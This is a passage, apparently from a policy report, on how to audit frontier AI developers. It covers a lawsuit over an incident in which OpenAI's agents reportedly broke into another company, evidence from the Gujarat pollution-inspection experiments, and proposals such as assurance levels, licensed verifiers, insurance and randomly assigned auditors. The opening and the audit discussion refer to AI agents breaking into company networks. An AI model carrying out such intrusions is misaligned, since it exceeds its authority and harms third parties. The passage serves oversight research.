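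The responses to the Hugging Face attack show how far apart the timescales are:

| Body | Step | Days after the first break-in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Received the alert that led it to the attack | 8 |
| European Commission | Sent its first formal requests to developers | 44 or 49 |
| Wijk and colleagues | Published their findings | 46 |
| California | Sued OpenAI | 128 |

By the time California sued, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and shelved its successor. A lawsuit is therefore a poor way to stop a dangerous model, although the prospect of being sued may make developers more careful with their next model.

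#### When a promise or a confession becomes evidence

The suit could give voluntary promises some legal force. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own policies. If the state wins on that point, a company that publishes a safety policy and ignores it could be liable for misleading people, even if no law required the policy. The same reasoning might apply to a company that signed the White House accord and ignored its auditor.

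This could also encourage companies to promise less. A developer can't break a pledge to pause if it never made one, so its lawyers may prefer vague policies that are hard to audit.

Disclosure raises a similar problem, because some of the state's evidence, including the count of more than 80 incidents, comes from OpenAI itself. A company that expects its disclosures to be used against it in court may look less hard for faults or write less down. Reducing penalties for faults that a developer finds, reports and fixes quickly would help, as long as this did not excuse the harm they had already caused.

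OpenAI faces pressure from other states as well. Fifteen of them have demanded information about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) report in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that eight attorneys general filed suits against the company on 14 October over a separate issue, ChatGPT's risks to children and vulnerable users. With so many states involved, one lenient official cannot end the scrutiny. However, developers could face conflicting court decisions about what they must do.

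### When more inspections changed little

Inspecting more often may not be enough, even for a government with real powers, as an experiment in Gujarat suggests. The state's pollution regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, which is more than any AI regulator has done to a developer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the regulator to roughly double inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random too, rather than choosing where to send inspectors.

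The inspectors cited the plants in this group for violations more than twice as often as they cited the other plants. Yet the plants in this group became only slightly more likely to obey the limits, and their average emissions did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect mainly to where the extra inspectors went. The regulator normally concentrated on the plants it suspected were dirtiest. By their estimate, it inspected half of all plants less than once a year and some of the worst up to ten times. Random inspections mostly reached ordinary plants and found fewer extreme violators. Because the regulator reserved its costly penalties for extreme cases, the extra citations led to few extra punishments.

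Suppose a plant slightly over its pollution limit could clean up for $20,000. A closure would cost it $100,000, but the regulator orders one after only 5% of inspections that find such a small violation. The plant's expected annual loss is $5,000 with one inspection a year and nearly $10,000 with two, so it saves money by continuing to pollute. The regulator would have to inspect it five times a year, or punish small violations more often, to make cleaning up cheaper.

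Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection reduced pollution three times as much when the regulator chose the plant as when the plant was chosen at random, so the study doesn't show that inspections are useless. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. The honest audits in the other Gujarat experiment, which led the worst polluters to clean up, were one way to supply that information.

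Random selection suits backchecks, which need a representative sample of an auditor's work. But inspections are meant to find and punish polluters, so a regulator with reliable suspicions should use them to choose whom to inspect.

For AI, the result supports Touzet's advice that the Commission should concentrate on the few companies building the most capable models. Sending the same questions to every developer would use up staff time on models that pose little danger. A regulator can easily identify those few companies, but it would find it much harder to decide which training run to examine, or which of the billions of monitoring records that OpenAI says it has reviewed. To make that choice, it needs tips from employees, incident reports and accurate outside audits. It also needs to punish violations short of a disaster. If developers expect no penalty until their agents have broken into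 another company, doubling inspections will give them little reason to act on an earlier warning.

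## Ways to divide an audit among the three

A regulator with too few staff to inspect every developer must leave some of the work to others. It can have others do the testing and judge the results itself, or let a private auditor do both and then check the auditor. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several such arrangements, and American lawmakers have begun to choose between them. In all five designs below, the developer would also keep testing its own models.

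| Design | Who sets the test | Who collects and judges the evidence | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public testers for the most dangerous questions | Public body, with private help | Public body for the most dangerous questions, private auditors for the rest | Taxpayers and the industry | Public body |
| Independent auditors with graded assurance | Auditor | Auditor | Usually the developer | A non-profit with government-approved standards |
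| Licensed verification organisations | Government sets the goal, the organisation designs the test | The organisation | Developer | Government, by withdrawing the licence |
| Insurers | Insurer | Insurer, or testers it hires | Developer, through its premium | The insurer's own losses |
| Appointed auditors with backchecks | Government institute | Auditor drawn by lot | A common fund | Government institute, by repeating some audits |

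### Public testers for the most dangerous questions

Stein and colleagues studied nine cases to find out under what conditions a public body does the auditing itself. Eight are American and cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, securities products, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms.

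Public bodies did more of the work where the possible harm to outsiders was greater, the risk was more uncertain, a company's claims cost more to verify, and the information involved was more secret. They also did more in industries with few companies. Stein and colleagues used rough measures of these conditions. They scored uncertainty, for example, by the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft.

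They turned this pattern into a rule. For each part of an audit, a government assesses how high the four conditions are. If they are high, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. If they are low, the work can go to whoever already has the staff, skills and access to do it cheaply.

One model could have several auditors. A government institute would test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, with access to a version without safeguards and perhaps to the weights. A security firm would check who at the developer can copy those weights, and a commercial laboratory would test the finished product with a standard set of harmful requests. The division could change over time. Governments can do much of the testing themselves while there are few developers and the risks are poorly understood, but they would need private auditors if hundreds of models required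 an audit each year.

Stein and colleagues looked at who audits in existing systems but not at how well they do it, so their rule could reproduce those systems' mistakes. One of their cases is the auditing of company accounts, and an earlier version of that system let Enron's auditor overlook signs of fraud. Hospital inspection, which they did not study, has also gone wrong. Medicare relies on a private accreditor even though a missed fault can kill a patient, and GAO found that this accreditor missed most of the hospitals with serious deficiencies.

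They acknowledge this limit, and assume that oversight works when the auditor's strengths suit the task. This assumption is most convincing for secrecy, because a government can give its testers classified information that it would not give a private firm. It is less convincing for the severity of harm, because a dangerous risk needs an accurate auditor, and the American bank supervisors show that a public body can be lenient.

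The rule would also give governments the tests for which their access to models is least certain, because CAISI and UK AISI can examine unreleased models only when developers agree. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators guarantee access by law.

### Independent auditors and four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the work to private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, because they don't want to rely entirely on governments having enough expertise and staff. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) indicate how much an auditor had to rely on the company's unverified claims. The last column of this table is inferred from their descriptions.

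| Level | What the auditor does | What readers still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems, relying heavily on what the company supplies | The company's information is accurate, and the main risks are not elsewhere in the company |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The records are genuine, and nothing important is missing |
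| AAL-3 | Makes fewer assumptions, and covers all the relevant systems, processes and risks | The company is not carrying out a well-organised deception |
| AAL-4 | Rules out any deception that would matter to the conclusion | The auditor is honest and competent |

Suppose a developer claims that it stops a training run within an hour of any serious alarm. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the policy and look at ten alarms the company picked. At the second, it would choose the alarms itself from the full log and interview the staff who handled them. But somebody could have deleted entries from the log, so at the third it might compare the log with a separate record, such as the electricity used by the company's computers. At the highest level, it would have to rule out deception altogether, which would require knowing that the company had no secret training runs on computers it never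 mentioned. These difficulties help explain why Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest levels out of reach for now.

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and they want the conclusion to expire when one of those assumptions stops being true, for instance because the developer has replaced the filter the auditor tested.

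The levels protect readers from a dishonest company better than from a dishonest auditor. In Gujarat, auditors could put their own instruments in a chimney instead of trusting the factory's figures, yet many reported false readings. An AAL-2 report by an auditor afraid of losing its client could be less reliable than an AAL-1 report by an auditor without that fear.

Brundage and colleagues separately propose measures meant to keep auditors independent, including standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of listed US companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

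These are sensible safeguards, but such a body would learn much more by repeating some of the tests than by reading the auditors' paperwork. Brundage and colleagues also don't say who should pay the auditors, asking only that someone urgently explore alternatives to having the audited company pay.

### Licensed verification organisations

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a market in private regulators in 2023. The government would set a required outcome, for example that a released model must not substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It would then license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to work out how to test for this, and developers would choose among them. An IVO that failed to secure the outcome could lose its licence.

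Supporters argue that developers understand the models better than officials do, and that any test written into law will soon be out of date. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises this case before criticising it. Supporters expect competition to keep the tests current, because an IVO that finds a faster way to detect a hidden ability should win customers. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom has written model legislation along these lines, adds that IVOs could separate the facts about a model from the political decision about what to do with it.

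But an IVO can also win customers by being lenient. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares IVOs with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and took their business elsewhere if an agency would not give the top rating. The government had certified the agencies, as it would certify IVOs. The penalties came years later and were never large enough to threaten the agencies.

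The delay matters because a distant penalty is a weak deterrent. Suppose an IVO's licence is worth $50 million, and an honest bad report would give it a 50% chance of losing a client worth $2 million, an expected loss of $1 million. If it would lose the licence at once, a false pass is profitable only when the chance of detection is below 2%. If it would lose the licence ten years later, and it discounts future money by 15% a year, that threshold rises to about 8%.

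Scholl also doubts that customers would reward a strict IVO. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code because they don't want it to burn down. But a business buying an AI model may prefer one with fewer restrictions, since most of the harm from serious misuse would fall on other people.

Evaluators already feel some pressure to please developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). METR takes no fees, so paying auditors from another source would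 not remove this pressure.

Defenders of IVOs can reply that a government that judges IVOs by outcomes will notice the lenient ones. That could work for common harms, such as fraud or leaked data, because a lenient IVO's clients would soon have a worse record than others. It would not work for catastrophes, because an IVO could pass dangerous models for years before one of them caused a disaster. For those risks, the government would have to base the licence on tests of the IVO itself.

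### Insurers with their own money at stake

AI Frontiers proposes replacing the auditor chosen by the developer with compulsory liability insurance. Insurers also compete for customers, but they have to pay the claims if they misjudge a model, so they have a reason to test properly and charge careless developers more.

This should work fairly well for ordinary harms. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's agent will delete customers' files and cause $50 million of damage. The insurer expects to lose $5 million, so it would spend $1 million on a test that led the developer to halve the risk.

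Catastrophes are harder to insure, because no insurer will promise to pay an unlimited sum. In the earlier example, a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. If the policy pays at most $5 billion, the insurer's expected loss is $50 million, but the total expected harm is $1 billion, so the premium would reflect only a twentieth of it. A law could require more cover, but insurers may not want to sell it. Brundage and colleagues mention that some insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies.

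Insurers also learn from past claims, and there have been few for serious AI accidents, so they would probably have to hire METR, Irregular or similar organisations to do the testing. That would still be an improvement in one respect, because the insurer would want to know about problems before it sold the policy. But it might not tell the public about them, because it has no reason to share a finding that helps it set better prices than its competitors.

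### Auditors drawn by lot, with a second check

None of these designs uses the arrangement with the strongest experimental support. That arrangement was tested in Gujarat, where someone other than the audited plants assigned and paid the auditors and checked some of their readings. Applied to the earlier example of a ban on releasing models that can break into a company network, an AI version could work as follows.

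1. A government institute writes the test and the threshold. It keeps some of the network's details secret so that nobody can train a model on them.
2. Every large developer pays a yearly levy into a common fund. The amount doesn't depend on any result.
3. The fund draws an auditor by lot from those qualified to run hacking tests, leaving out any that has other business with the developer, and pays it a fixed fee.
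4. The developer gives the auditor the model with and without its safeguards, and stores an exact copy.
5. The auditor runs the test, judges the logs and sends both logs and verdict to the institute. The developer may correct factual errors.
6. The institute picks half of the year's audits by lot and repeats them on the stored copies. The fund pays a bonus to auditors whose results hold up.
7. A regulator with legal powers decides whether the developer may release the model.

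The cost looks manageable. If 20 models a year each needed a $3 million audit, and ten of those audits were repeated at $1 million each, the total would be $70 million a year. Split equally among six developers, the bill would be about $12 million each, near the bottom of the range that Koivula and Tlaie suggested for their common fund.

#### Competition without clients

Scholl notes that mandatory random assignment was part of the solution discussed for credit ratings, but thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve IVOs' tests. An auditor that gets the same work however good its tests are has little reason to invent a better method.

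This is a good objection to a plain lottery, but auditors who don't compete for clients can still compete on accuracy. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, the most accurate auditors earned more, and an AI fund could also give them a larger share of the work.

To do this, the fund would need to know which auditors are accurate. It could ask a developer to train known faults into copies of a model and see how many each auditor found. With ten such faults, an auditor that usually misses half would have only about a 1% chance of finding nine or more, while one that usually misses a tenth would have about a 75% chance. Comparing auditors by their ordinary verdicts would take far more models than developers release. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and a good score on them would be little evidence of how well an auditor judges a company's safety culture.

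#### When the test itself is wrong

An institute that only repeats an auditor's hacking test will catch careless mistakes, but it won't discover that the test was too easy. It should therefore spend part of each backcheck trying its own methods.

The design also gives the government a lot of influence, since it writes the test and checks the auditors. An administration that wanted to help its own AI companies could write an easy test, and even honest auditors would then report that every model had passed. Publishing the test after each round would make this easier to spot, as would letting another country's institute do some of the backchecks. Publication is more realistic, because developers and their home governments might refuse to share unreleased models abroad.

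Nobody has tried the full arrangement on AI, and the pool of qualified auditors may be too small for a real lottery. A government could start with hacking tests, which several organisations can already run.

### What lawmakers have chosen

American lawmakers have mostly favoured verification organisations that the developer chooses and pays.

| | Must the developer have an audit? | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who receives the findings |
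|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | No | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| California's expert report (November 2026) | Yes | Developer, or possibly the state | Developer | State regulators |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes, for the largest developers | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Federal overseers |

#### California's two laws

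Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must decide by January 2028 how an auditor qualifies as an IVO and how it loses that status. The developer may pay an IVO reasonable market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

That condition rules out the crudest form of bribery, but a developer can still pay the agreed fee for an unfavorable report and hire a different auditor next year.

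SB 813 also lets each IVO propose its own benchmarks and methods. Two developers could therefore both announce IVO approval even though their models had undergone very different tests. An earlier version of the bill would have had a state commission write the standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law instead requires the agency to convene working groups to help identify standards. Their members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will have a say in the standards.

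Lawmakers also removed the main reward for using an IVO. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. Developers now have less reason to buy an audit, but also less reason to look for a lenient one, because an undeserved pass no longer protects them as much in court.

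BSA, a software industry group, objected that the state should decide where independent verification is needed before regulating the organisations that provide it. BSA also warned that customers and courts might expect a state-approved IVO even where another kind of check would be better. The first objection has some merit, since SB 813 requires no audits. But training and approving auditors takes time, and a state that starts only once audits are required could have a rule that nobody is qualified to apply, as happened with the EU's high-risk duties.

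AB 1405 covers a wider group. From January 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must first join a public register. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.

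The law forbids auditors from negotiating for a job with the developer during the audit, which closes a gap that Bak-Coleman found in the evaluators' own standard. But they can take a job there as soon as the audit ends. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that lawmakers dropped a 12-month wait from an earlier draft, along with a duty on the state to keep certain reports for years. The auditor now gives its report to the developer and keeps its own copy for at least ten years. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register, but nothing in the law's official summary suggests that it will routinely repeat audits.

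#### The expert report

On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that moved some of these deadlines forward by about a year and asked four experts, including Hadfield, to recommend stronger rules. The state released the resulting report on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and use.

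Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their findings without redactions, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. Regulators could then read the kind of evidence that OpenAI may now remove from its assessors' published reports. These findings would let officials order a shutdown if a model posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court.

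The experts also asked the state to consider assigning auditors itself. This is the part of the report closest to the Gujarat reform, but it is only a suggestion, and developers would apparently still pay the auditors. CalMatters reports that the state would add a surcharge to these fees to fund a public computing service. The surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a quick one. A flat levy on developers could raise the same money without giving them a reason to cut back on testing, and it could also cover the auditors' fees.

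Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan worries more that companies will stage voluntary tests for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that. They may both be right about different companies. A developer that invites METR in to find its faults will learn more than one that is complying with a rule, but a developer that would never have invited an auditor will learn something only if the law requires an audit.

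The recommendations need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

#### Congress and other states

The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). The IVOs would audit how well a developer manages risk and report to federal overseers. AI Frontiers objects because it expects developers to choose and pay the IVOs in most cases.

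Reporting to the government is still better than reporting only to the developer. An overseer that received every IVO's findings could notice if one IVO never failed anyone, but it would need the power to repeat some of the tests to find out whether that IVO was lenient.

Connecticut has passed a law creating a multi-year pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from one would help a company in court without fully protecting it. If the state also had a second body repeat a sample of the tests behind the certificates, the pilot could provide the first measured miss rates for private AI auditors. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the idea.

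#### The EU's code of practice

A company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agrees to evaluate its most capable models itself and to appoint qualified independent evaluators to test them too. It may skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through this process, or if the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none.

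The second exception is understandable while the field is small, but it gives a reluctant developer an excuse. A company could offer access so narrow, or a schedule so short, that every good evaluator declined. The AI Office can guard against this by asking to see the terms offered and contacting the evaluators who turned them down.
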